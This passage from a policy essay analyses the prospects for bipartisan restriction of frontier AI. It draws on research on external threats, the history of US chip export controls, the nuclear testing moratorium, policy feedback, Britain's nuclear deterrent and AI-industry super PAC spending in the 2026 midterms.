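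The Senate's votes on a permitting bill show how hard it is to hold a two-thirds majority together. On November 9, 73 senators voted to advance the bill, which speeds up approvals for energy projects and data centres. Trump supported it, but ten days later the Senate passed it by only 62 to 33, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). With 95 senators voting, overriding a veto would have taken 64 votes. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill on December 1. The bill also limits the government's ability to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, so a later government would find it harder to stop projects approved now.

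Trump could reduce the number of votes needed to pass a frontier AI law by dropping his objection, much as Merkel ended her party's resistance in 2011. Four Republican senators would then be enough if the Democrats stayed united. About two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he signed an accord on it, but he has not yet accepted a binding rule for the companies.

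## A foreign rival as common ground

Trump signed the permitting bill on December 3, 2026. He thanked its Democratic sponsors by name, called "bipartisan" perhaps the most important word in describing it, and presented it as a way to compete with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026). Many scholars and commentators expect a foreign danger to bring parties together like this, an idea political scientists call the external threat hypothesis. Its supporters usually cite the Cold War, when Democrats and Republicans often cooperated on foreign policy, and the division that followed the Soviet Union's collapse.

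That evidence is weak, because American politics changed in other ways over the same decades. Southern states moved to the Republicans, and new rules in Congress rewarded party discipline. Either change could have divided the parties even if the Soviet Union had survived. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, therefore used three studies to look for the effect over shorter periods.

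### What happens to party divisions in a crisis

Myrick first examined speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 that mentioned any of 30 countries that had triggered a total of 71 security crises for the United States. For each country in each Congress, software predicted a speaker's party from the words of the speech. Accuracy of 50 percent meant the parties talked about the country in the same way, and higher accuracy meant they differed more.

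In the comparison most favourable to the hypothesis, a crisis made the software 1.2 percentage points less accurate. The effect shrank or vanished once Myrick controlled for changes that affected speech about every country in the same Congress. A few crises before 1940 accounted for much of the link, and recent crises have coincided with slightly more division. Results were similar for crises that turned violent or involved the Soviet Union.

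Her second study used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president. The gap narrowed during crises, but half of that effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. Divisions in Congress and the approach of an election explained far more of the gap than crises did. Even the unity after the September 11, 2001 attacks was brief. Within two years, the gap in approval and the partisanship of speeches about foreign adversaries had both reached record highs.

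The third study was an experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Most of them read a short report about the threat from China, based on a real intelligence assessment, while a control group read nothing. Myrick told half of the readers that the report came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that it came from the Trump administration.

When experts were the source, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether China was a threat shrank to about a third of its size in the control group. When Trump was the source, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, so the gap grew to twice its size in the control group. Neither version made people feel significantly warmer towards the other party.

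Later experiments support only some of Myrick's findings. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, warnings about China made both parties' supporters favour a more assertive foreign policy, whichever party's administration gave the warning. Both sides moved by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed about the same. That contradicts Myrick's finding that a partisan messenger drives people apart, but not her finding that a threat leaves hostility between the parties unchanged. *Us And Them* (2025) found that even a vivid foreign threat does not reduce polarisation by itself, and argues that the leaders of both parties also have to agree about the danger. If so, a foreign rival cannot be relied on to make leaders agree, although it may help those who already agree to persuade their voters.

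Myrick's speech study measures whether the parties talk differently, not whether they would vote differently, so its results are compatible with agreement on a narrow policy. A Republican could denounce Chinese communism and a Democrat could denounce corporate greed while both supported a ban on selling China a particular chip.

### Why a shared fear does not settle the policy

In the experiment, the experts' report brought the two parties' supporters together on whether China was a threat, but not on whether military force against it would be acceptable. When Trump was the source, the gap on military force roughly doubled.

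Politicians who fear the same outcome can still favor different policies if they disagree about what would prevent it. Two senators might both want Chinese AI developers to be as far behind as possible in 2031. One would refuse to sell them advanced chips, because she expects China to need a decade to make its own equivalents. The other would sell them slightly outdated chips, because he expects a ban to give Huawei, a Chinese competitor of Nvidia, enough customers to catch up sooner. They disagree about the chip industry, and a more alarming intelligence briefing on China would probably make each of them more certain of their position.

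### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, for sales of the most powerful chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then legally sold China versions of its best chips with the same computing performance but slower data exchange.

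In October 2023 the administration closed this gap by replacing the test of data exchange with one for performance per unit of chip area. It also extended license requirements to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the new rule allowed. The chip was much weaker for training models but still useful for running them.

A week before leaving office in January 2025, Biden's officials issued a far broader regulation, the diffusion rule. It let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely, barred China and other adversaries from buying them, and capped sales to most other countries. Nvidia and several Republican senators objected that the caps would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

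Trump left the core of the October 2023 rules in place, although they also dated from the last two years of Biden's presidency, when regulations are supposed to be most vulnerable. Timing alone therefore does not explain why they survived and the diffusion rule did not. The October 2023 rules targeted China and had been in force for more than a year. The diffusion rule also restricted countries that few politicians regarded as rivals, and its main requirements had not yet taken effect.

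Trump's policy on weaker chips changed repeatedly. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which was stricter than Biden's policy. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

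In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip that Biden's rules had kept out of China. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Licensing records released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. In May the two chipmakers had not yet shipped any of the chips, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, as Lau and colleagues report. At least in its first months, the decision mattered more as a precedent than as a source of computing power.

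Trump could make all these changes because the law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In an interview for Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick has since argued that growing political divisions cause bigger swings in foreign policy from one administration to the next. Chip policy only partly fits this pattern. The diffusion rule ended after a change of government, but the same president reversed himself on the H20 and H200, and members of his own party opposed the last of those decisions.

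Neither Biden nor Trump let Nvidia sell its newest chips to China. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping the Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, out of China. He did change how much less advanced the chips sold to China had to be.

### What Congress kept supporting

Members of both parties tried to limit the president's discretion before he approved H200 sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling to China. In October 2025 Senate leaders put it in a package of noncontroversial amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Banks promoted it as an "America first" measure on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it would stop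 small businesses and startups from having to wait behind Chinese technology giants.

The Senate passed the whole defence bill by 77 votes to 20, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate passes 914b defense policy bill after resolving gridlock on amendments* (2025). That vote is poor evidence of support for the chip measure, because a senator could have voted for the bill in order to fund the armed forces. The measure's inclusion among the noncontroversial amendments is better evidence, since a determined opponent could have objected. House and Senate negotiators still left it out of the final bill after Nvidia, backed by the White House, lobbied against it.

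Banks and others made stronger proposals in 2026. By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of three of them with significant support from both parties, and senators planned to add all three to their defence bill, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | The July version required a licence for each export; the newer one contains a ban |
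| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Few changes |
| MATCH Act | Seek allies' agreement to restrict chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls to foreign companies | Companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version banned it |

The table draws on Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* and, for the July text, a release from Banks's office. Lawmakers circulated a fourth proposal, the BLADE Act, for the defence bill in November, but it was not among the three that leaders had approved by early December. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The department had already restricted some of these rentals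 with its own rule in mid-November.

The proposals gained support that month, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. On December 1 he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that most Republicans had stayed quiet when Trump approved the H200. Now Speaker Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, John Thune called new limits highly probable, and Hakeem Jeffries supported adding them to the defence bill. The committees had approved the measures months earlier, so the controversy mainly made it harder for leaders to remove them again.

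On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed from lawmakers. The final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to pass the defence bill. MeriTalk reported in June that committees had approved the two original versions by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version by mid-October. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

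In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump will have to sign this bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent.

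Eastland reports that the proposed ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The Business Times expects the measures to stop a future president from trading chip controls away, but a ban of exactly 18 months from December 2026 would expire in mid-2028, while Trump was still president.

The agreement is also narrower than the strong language about China suggests. Senator Jim Banks's office described the July version of AI OVERWATCH as writing the administration's H200 rule into law. The later ban on Blackwell-class chips covers sales that Trump already opposes. Congress would restrict Trump by preventing him from changing his mind, but members have not agreed to end the H200 sales he approved.

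Legislators of both parties have still supported tighter controls more consistently than either president. One possible reason is that Trump took the softer position. In Myrick's experiment, Democrats ignored a warning about China when it came from him. On chip sales, Democrats can be tough on China and oppose Trump at the same time. In September, while Trump was meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to pressure Trump, pictured in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Some Democrats might be less enthusiastic if a president demanded a total ban.

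### Race ahead, deny chips or negotiate

Politicians draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Trump uses it to argue for building faster. When he signed the permitting law, he complained that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while the United States had built one. Johnson used it to reject a moratorium on AI development. On this view, a restriction on American companies helps China unless China accepts it too.

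Huang favours racing ahead by selling as well as building. He argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Nvidia profits from the sales, but he could still be right. That depends on whether Huawei lacks customers or the means to make enough good chips. If it lacks equipment, more customers will help it little, and the MATCH Act would do more than a sales ban to keep it behind.

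Banks, Warren and two Republican House committee chairs, Brian Mast (foreign affairs) and John Moolenaar (China), want to deny China the chips. Denial appeals to both parties partly because it requires little of American voters and doesn't limit what American developers may build. Supporters can also combine it with racing China on AI. The July version of AI OVERWATCH directed the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

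Others, including Rob Wiblin, want an American lead so that the United States can negotiate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a decisive lead, in part by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing with it. Amodei was describing a way to win, whereas Wiblin would use a lead to seek a slowdown.

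People who want chip controls for their own sake and people who want them as leverage can vote for the same bill, but they may disagree once talks begin. The controls work as leverage only if the United States can offer to relax them. If a law made the ban permanent, the president could not make that offer unless Congress agreed to amend the law. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such a constraint can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing less. But it could make any deal impossible if China insisted on getting the chips.

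The race argument is the hardest for supporters of domestic restrictions to counter. They can answer that losing control of a superintelligent system would harm both countries, so neither gains by building one first. That answer persuades only people who think the danger is real and near. Those who doubt it will see a restriction as helping China, and more evidence of Chinese progress will strengthen that view.

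### The halt to nuclear testing

The American halt to nuclear testing shows that a country can limit itself for decades while its rivals remain dangerous. The last American test was on September 23, 1992. Nine days later President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed a moratorium he disliked. Republican Senator Mark Hatfield had sponsored it with two Democrats, James Exon and George Mitchell. Congress had attached it to a spending bill that also funded a large physics project in Bush's home state of Texas.

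Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and on October 13, 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48. Bower (2008) writes that people regarded the vote as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. No later president has secured the treaty's ratification, but George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Trump in his first term and Joe Biden all continued the moratorium.

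Since May 1998, the halt in American nuclear testing has depended on each president's decision. The 1992 law prohibited American tests after September 1996 only until another country conducted one, and India and Pakistan both did so that month. George W. Bush opposed the test-ban treaty but still did not test. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, and in 2020 Trump's officials discussed resuming American tests but did not go ahead. Presidents of both parties therefore kept the halt when they had the power and a possible reason to end it.

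Rivalry helps explain why. The United States had already conducted more than a thousand tests, far more than China, so a worldwide halt preserved its advantage in data. Clinton also gave the weapons laboratories a well-funded programme to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they could report that the weapons still worked. Supporters of disarmament and of a strong arsenal could accept the same policy, much as politicians with different aims accept chip controls.

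A halt on frontier AI would preserve the American lead only if China observed it too. A worldwide network of instruments can detect most nuclear explosions, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act could help them find the chips.

On October 30, 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced that he had instructed officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, citing their testing programmes. Russia had recently tested a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, but the Soviet Union's last known nuclear explosion was in 1990 and China's was in 1996. Trump then said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.

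Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said that the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. On November 5 President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to prepare proposals on possible tests of their own. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of a small secret explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the international monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. More than three months after Trump's instruction, the United States had not exploded a weapon.

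The halt on nuclear testing had survived changes of government, but a president could call it into question with a single social media post. Practical obstacles helped protect it. Officials had estimated that a fully instrumented explosion would take two to three years to prepare, giving opponents in Congress time to withhold the money. An AI company could resume a halted training run much sooner, so a moratorium on frontier AI that rested only on the president's choice would be easier to end than the halt on nuclear testing.

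### Why hawks find arms control easier

Leaders known for toughness towards a rival (hawks) can often agree to limits that would politically ruin a leader known for wanting accommodation (a dove). The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains this through credibility. Voters and most senators cannot easily judge whether an arms control treaty is safe, so they look at who supports it.

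An example with invented numbers shows why the supporter's reputation matters. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good for the country. A hawkish president supports 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, so his support raises the chance that a treaty is good from 50 to 90 percent. A dovish president supports every good treaty but also 80 percent of the bad ones, so her support raises the chance only to about 56 percent. Her support is therefore weaker evidence that a treaty is good, even if her treaty is just as good as his.

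A dovish president can close this credibility gap by winning the endorsement of a well-informed legislator. If a hawkish senator who judges treaties as strictly as the hawkish president supports her treaty, the chance that it is good rises to about 92 percent. The senator knows the endorsement is valuable and can ask for something in return, such as money for new weapons. This concession is the ratification premium. Kreps and colleagues include such side payments in their formal model when the president is a dove.

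Some votes fit the theory. In 1988 the Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5. In 2010 it approved Obama's New START treaty by 71 to 26, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Clinton failed to win comparable support for the test ban treaty in 1999. Even Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, voted against it. But Republican leaders had given Clinton little time to bargain, and the treaties differed, so these votes don't show how much a president's reputation mattered.

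*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses another model to suggest that hawks have a weakness too. In the model, a hawk can reopen an agreement after an election more effectively than a dove because a hawk's threat to walk away is believable. If voters choose between candidates by what they expect each to do next, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a pre-election deal that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, a hawk accepts a worse deal than a dove would.

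Trump's reputation would help him less with an AI agreement than Reagan's did with missiles. He has been more willing than many in Congress to sell chips to China, so senators worried about China might not take his signature as proof that a deal was safe. Banks or Mast could reassure them, but would probably ask for stricter chip controls in return. A Democratic president would face the same demand, and meeting it could rule out offering China looser chip controls, the concession it most wanted.

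## Companies, workers and voters with a stake in the policy

People who earn their living from a policy have a reason to defend it whichever party is in office, and that reason is steadier than fear of a foreign rival, which rises and falls with events. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effect on the groups that later defend or attack it.

Policy feedback begins when a policy benefits a group through contracts, subsidies, jobs or legal rights. Members of the group then make choices that are worthwhile only if the policy continues. A company builds a factory, for example, and a worker trains for a trade and buys a house nearby. Both now have more to lose, so they organise and withdraw votes or donations from any party that threatens the policy. Eventually the leaders of both parties stop threatening it.

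American pensions are a standard example of a policy that gives people a stake in keeping it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the federal pension, made older people unusually active citizens by giving them an income to protect. In May 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed deep cuts to early retirees' benefits. Within days the Senate, which his party controlled, voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against such cuts.

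Feedback can therefore produce agreement between parties that have never made a bargain. A governing party keeps the policy because it fears the policy's beneficiaries, and would do so even if it expected nothing from its rival. In the repeated game, by contrast, it shows restraint because it wants its rival to do the same later.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them and found that the size of the original majority poorly predicted how they fared. In 1986 the Senate approved its version of a tax reform by 97 votes to 3. The final law cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 percent and closed many tax breaks to pay for it. But few taxpayers organised to defend the lower rates, and the industries that had lost their breaks kept their lobbyists. By 1993 Congress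 had raised the top rate to 39.6 percent, and it kept adding new breaks.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the policy lasted because it transformed the industry. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new companies entered, and some of the old ones went bankrupt. Congress also closed the agency that had set fares and routes. To restore the old system, a later government would have had to rebuild the agency and fight companies that had spent heavily on adapting to deregulation.

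Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that served the old interests and gives new groups a reason to invest. By that test, a law requiring outside audits of frontier models has better prospects than a ban on superintelligence. The law would create audit firms that depend on it for business, and developers that had paid to comply would want their competitors to bear the same cost. Hardly anyone would have a financial reason to defend a ban, while the companies it restricted would gain much from repeal.

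### Who gains from pursuit and who from restriction

Pursuing a technology usually creates a few large winners. If the US government split a $1 billion subsidy equally among five AI companies, each would gain $200 million and could afford a team of lobbyists. The subsidy would cost each of about 130 million American households less than $8, too little for most people to write a letter about. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member can leave the work to others and still share in the benefit, so the group often fails to organise.

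Restricting frontier AI spreads the benefits even more thinly. If a limit on frontier models prevents a disaster, almost everybody gains, but nobody can identify the people it saved, while the companies know exactly which product they could not sell.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Some restrictions give companies a reason to defend them. In another of Patashnik's cases, a 1990 law limited sulphur dioxide from American power stations by giving their owners tradable permits to pollute. The permits were valuable and some owners had invested in cleaner equipment, so they had reason to defend the scheme. Local limits on new data centres may give companies that already own one a similar reason. Existing sites would face less competition and might charge higher rents, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

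Pursuing frontier AI can also concentrate harms on a few people, such as those who live next to a noisy data centre. And the people who benefit may be too few to protect the policy. In 1992, Congress halted nuclear testing and funded a particle accelerator in the same bill. The accelerator was expected to create thousands of jobs, but nearly all the construction was in Texas. Congress cancelled it a year later, after spending about $2 billion.

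### The Collingridge dilemma

Feedback makes the timing of a restriction important. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

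The Warnock Committee avoided the dilemma because it set its 14-day limit on embryo research decades before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, so no laboratory, job or treatment depended on going past it. Legislators had a similar opportunity with AI in 2021, when Jacobson and colleagues found AI developers poorly organised in Colorado, but few people then had evidence that the systems were dangerous. By 2026 the evidence was much better, but the industry was also much better at lobbying.

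Governments can restrict a technology even after it is widely used. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits by then and could expect to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell, although a company that is good at making models safe might gain from a rule requiring safety.

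Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that a government can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. Both sides of the AI dispute can use his argument. Supporters of restriction want to act before society depends on AI, while supporters of pursuing it can answer that an early rule rests on guesswork and may become just as entrenched as the technology.

### Britain's nuclear weapons

British governments of both main parties have kept nuclear weapons since the 1950s. This is one of the longest-lasting cases of cross-party agreement to pursue a dangerous technology. In January 1947 Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister, and five other ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, without discussing it in the full cabinet. Attlee left out two senior ministers who had objected to the cost at an earlier meeting. Parliament learned of the work in May 1948, from a brief answer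 to a question the government had arranged. Winston Churchill's Conservatives took over the project in 1951 and tested Britain's first bomb the following year.

Policy feedback cannot explain this decision, because hardly anyone yet made a living from the bomb. Attlee's government feared the Soviet Union and could not be sure of American protection, and the United States had just stopped sharing its nuclear research. Secrecy also let Attlee avoid a fight within his own party.

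By 1964, sunk costs were part of the argument over British nuclear weapons. Labour had criticised the Conservatives' plan to carry American Polaris missiles on British submarines before winning that year's election. Denis Healey, the new defence secretary, recalled in *The Time of My Life* (1989) that the navy could still have converted the first submarines to carry conventional weapons at no extra cost. According to Healey, the prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked him not to tell the rest of the cabinet, because Wilson wanted to justify continuing the programme by arguing that it was past the point of no return. Wilson kept four submarines and cancelled a fifth.

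Labour broke with the policy in opposition. Its 1982 conference voted by a two-thirds majority for unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain would give up its nuclear weapons whatever other states did. In 1983 the party won 27.6 percent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. It kept a non-nuclear policy in 1987 and lost again. Conservative posters that year showed a British soldier with his hands up above the words "Labour's policy on arms".

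It is uncertain how many votes this lost Labour, because the party had also split in 1981, voters doubted its leader, and Britain had just won the Falklands War. Many voters opposed buying Trident, the American missile that was to replace Polaris, but polls also found that most people opposed giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally.

The clearest sign of feedback came from Barrow-in-Furness, the town in north-west England where the submarines are built. Albert Booth, a former Labour cabinet minister who supported disarmament, lost the seat to a Conservative in 1983. Labour's leader, Neil Kinnock, persuaded the party to drop unilateral disarmament in 1989, and Labour won Barrow back in 1992 despite losing the general election. The people with the most to lose from disarmament did vote against the party that proposed it, though one seat cannot show what happened nationally.

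In March 2007 Tony Blair's Labour government asked the House of Commons to approve steps towards replacing the submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles. MPs agreed by 409 votes to 161. Nearly 90 Labour MPs voted against, so Blair needed Conservative votes to win. The Conservatives later governed in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who wanted a cheaper alternative, and postponed the final decision on building. In July 2016, with the Conservatives governing alone, the Commons approved four new submarines by 472 votes to 117. The programme has a budget of £31 billion and a reserve of £10 billion.

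Labour's leader in 2016, Jeremy Corbyn, voted against the submarines, but 140 of his MPs voted for them and 47 voted against. Unions helped to divide the party. The GMB, which represents shipyard workers, campaigned for renewal. Unite opposed nuclear weapons in principle but put its members' jobs first until a government could guarantee them equivalent work. Its largest predecessor, the Transport and General Workers' Union, had supported unilateral disarmament in the 1980s despite having members in the defence industry. Those workers' interests decided the union's policy only after its leaders gave them priority.

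In 2026 the two main parties still agree on keeping nuclear weapons. Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats all promised at the 2024 election to keep four submarines, with one always at sea, and Reform UK also supports the deterrent. The Green Party, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists, want to get rid of the weapons. The SNP's position doesn't fit the feedback explanation well, because the submarines' base in western Scotland supports thousands of jobs, yet the party has governed Scotland since 2007 while promising to remove the weapons. It has managed this partly by offering to keep the base open for conventional forces.

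Jobs made the British programme harder to leave, though neither jobs nor a bargain between the parties had started it. AI companies have no equivalent of the shipyard at Barrow. A shipyard employs thousands of people in one town for decades, while a data centre needs many workers to build but few to run. The industry's strongest supporters are investors, who can give money to candidates anywhere.

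### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. They must report donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, wants one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Public First, which wants stricter rules, also works in both parties. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Its political committee had raised $80 million, half of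 it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed FEC records.

Anthropic is an exception to the general lack of rich backers for restricting frontier AI. It could be donating because it fears the technology or because it expects rules to burden its competitors more than itself, and the amounts donated would look the same under either motive.

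Groups can announce much larger sums than they report in their filings. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Affiliated groups may account for some of the difference. One of them, a nonprofit that runs ads about AI policy, does not have to name its donors.

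HR NEWS also summarises a late-October analysis of FEC records by the news site The Intercept. It found that the two biggest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The same money can have more influence in a safe seat's primary, because fewer people vote in it and it in effect chooses the member of Congress.

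For the whole campaign, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at no less than $54 million and Public First's at more than $63 million. The second figure comes from Public First itself rather than a filing. Some of the main contests were:

| Candidate | Who spent | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York | Leading the Future, against him | Over $8 million | Lost primary |
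| Alex Bores (D), New York | Public First, for him | $15 million | Lost primary |
| Scott Wiener (D), California | Public First, for him | $3 million | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina | Public First, for her | Over $1.6 million | Won primary |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois | Leading the Future, for her | Over $1 million | Won primary |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida | Leading the Future, for him | Over $300,000 | Won |
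| Four Republicans in Texas | Leading the Future, for them | $1.4 million in total | Won primary or reached runoff |
| Byron Donalds (R), governor of Florida | Leading the Future, for him | Over $2 million | Won |
| Darline Graham (R), Senate, South Carolina | American Mission and a linked committee, for her | $4.8 million | Lost |

The amount spent against Bores comes from FEC records that Scripps News reviewed. The other amounts come from news accounts, including Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

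NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates supported by the industry network Leading the Future, and 10 among the 17 supported by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were then undecided, and Democrats later won one of them, in Mississippi, where the network had backed the Republican. These success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

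Bores had written New York's law on frontier AI, so his defeat should have frightened other legislators. The defeat also damaged the network that helped defeat him. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again.

The candidates Leading the Future backed also did not reliably agree with its donors. Donalds ended up supporting state AI rules that the donors opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But the industry can succeed without many loyal allies, because Congress has not restricted frontier models and opponents of restrictions only have to block a bill.

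Public First may find it hard to keep support for AI restrictions bipartisan. It backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks. But UA.News reports that several other Republicans it backed lost, and its best-known winners, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, are Democrats who wrote state AI laws. If the candidates it helps elect continue to be mainly Democrats, Republicans will have more reason to see AI safety as a Democratic issue.

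### What voters said in the exit poll

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Many reports quote the combined figure of 56 percent. Of those polled, 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

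Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the 56 percent as an answer about "AI and data centers" together, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about superintelligence would have given the same reply. Voters could also call several issues crucial, so the figure does not show that AI decided the election. CBS News (2026) described the election mainly as a verdict on Trump and the economy. Wiblin, who wants AI to have mattered, ranks it as perhaps only the fourth or fifth cause of the backlash against the Republicans.

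CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. The party's electoral risk came from independents and Democrats, and some Republican candidates moved towards those voters' position. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make the state the centre of AI development. He then announced a halt to new data-centre permits, but still lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium.

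### How many ballot measures passed

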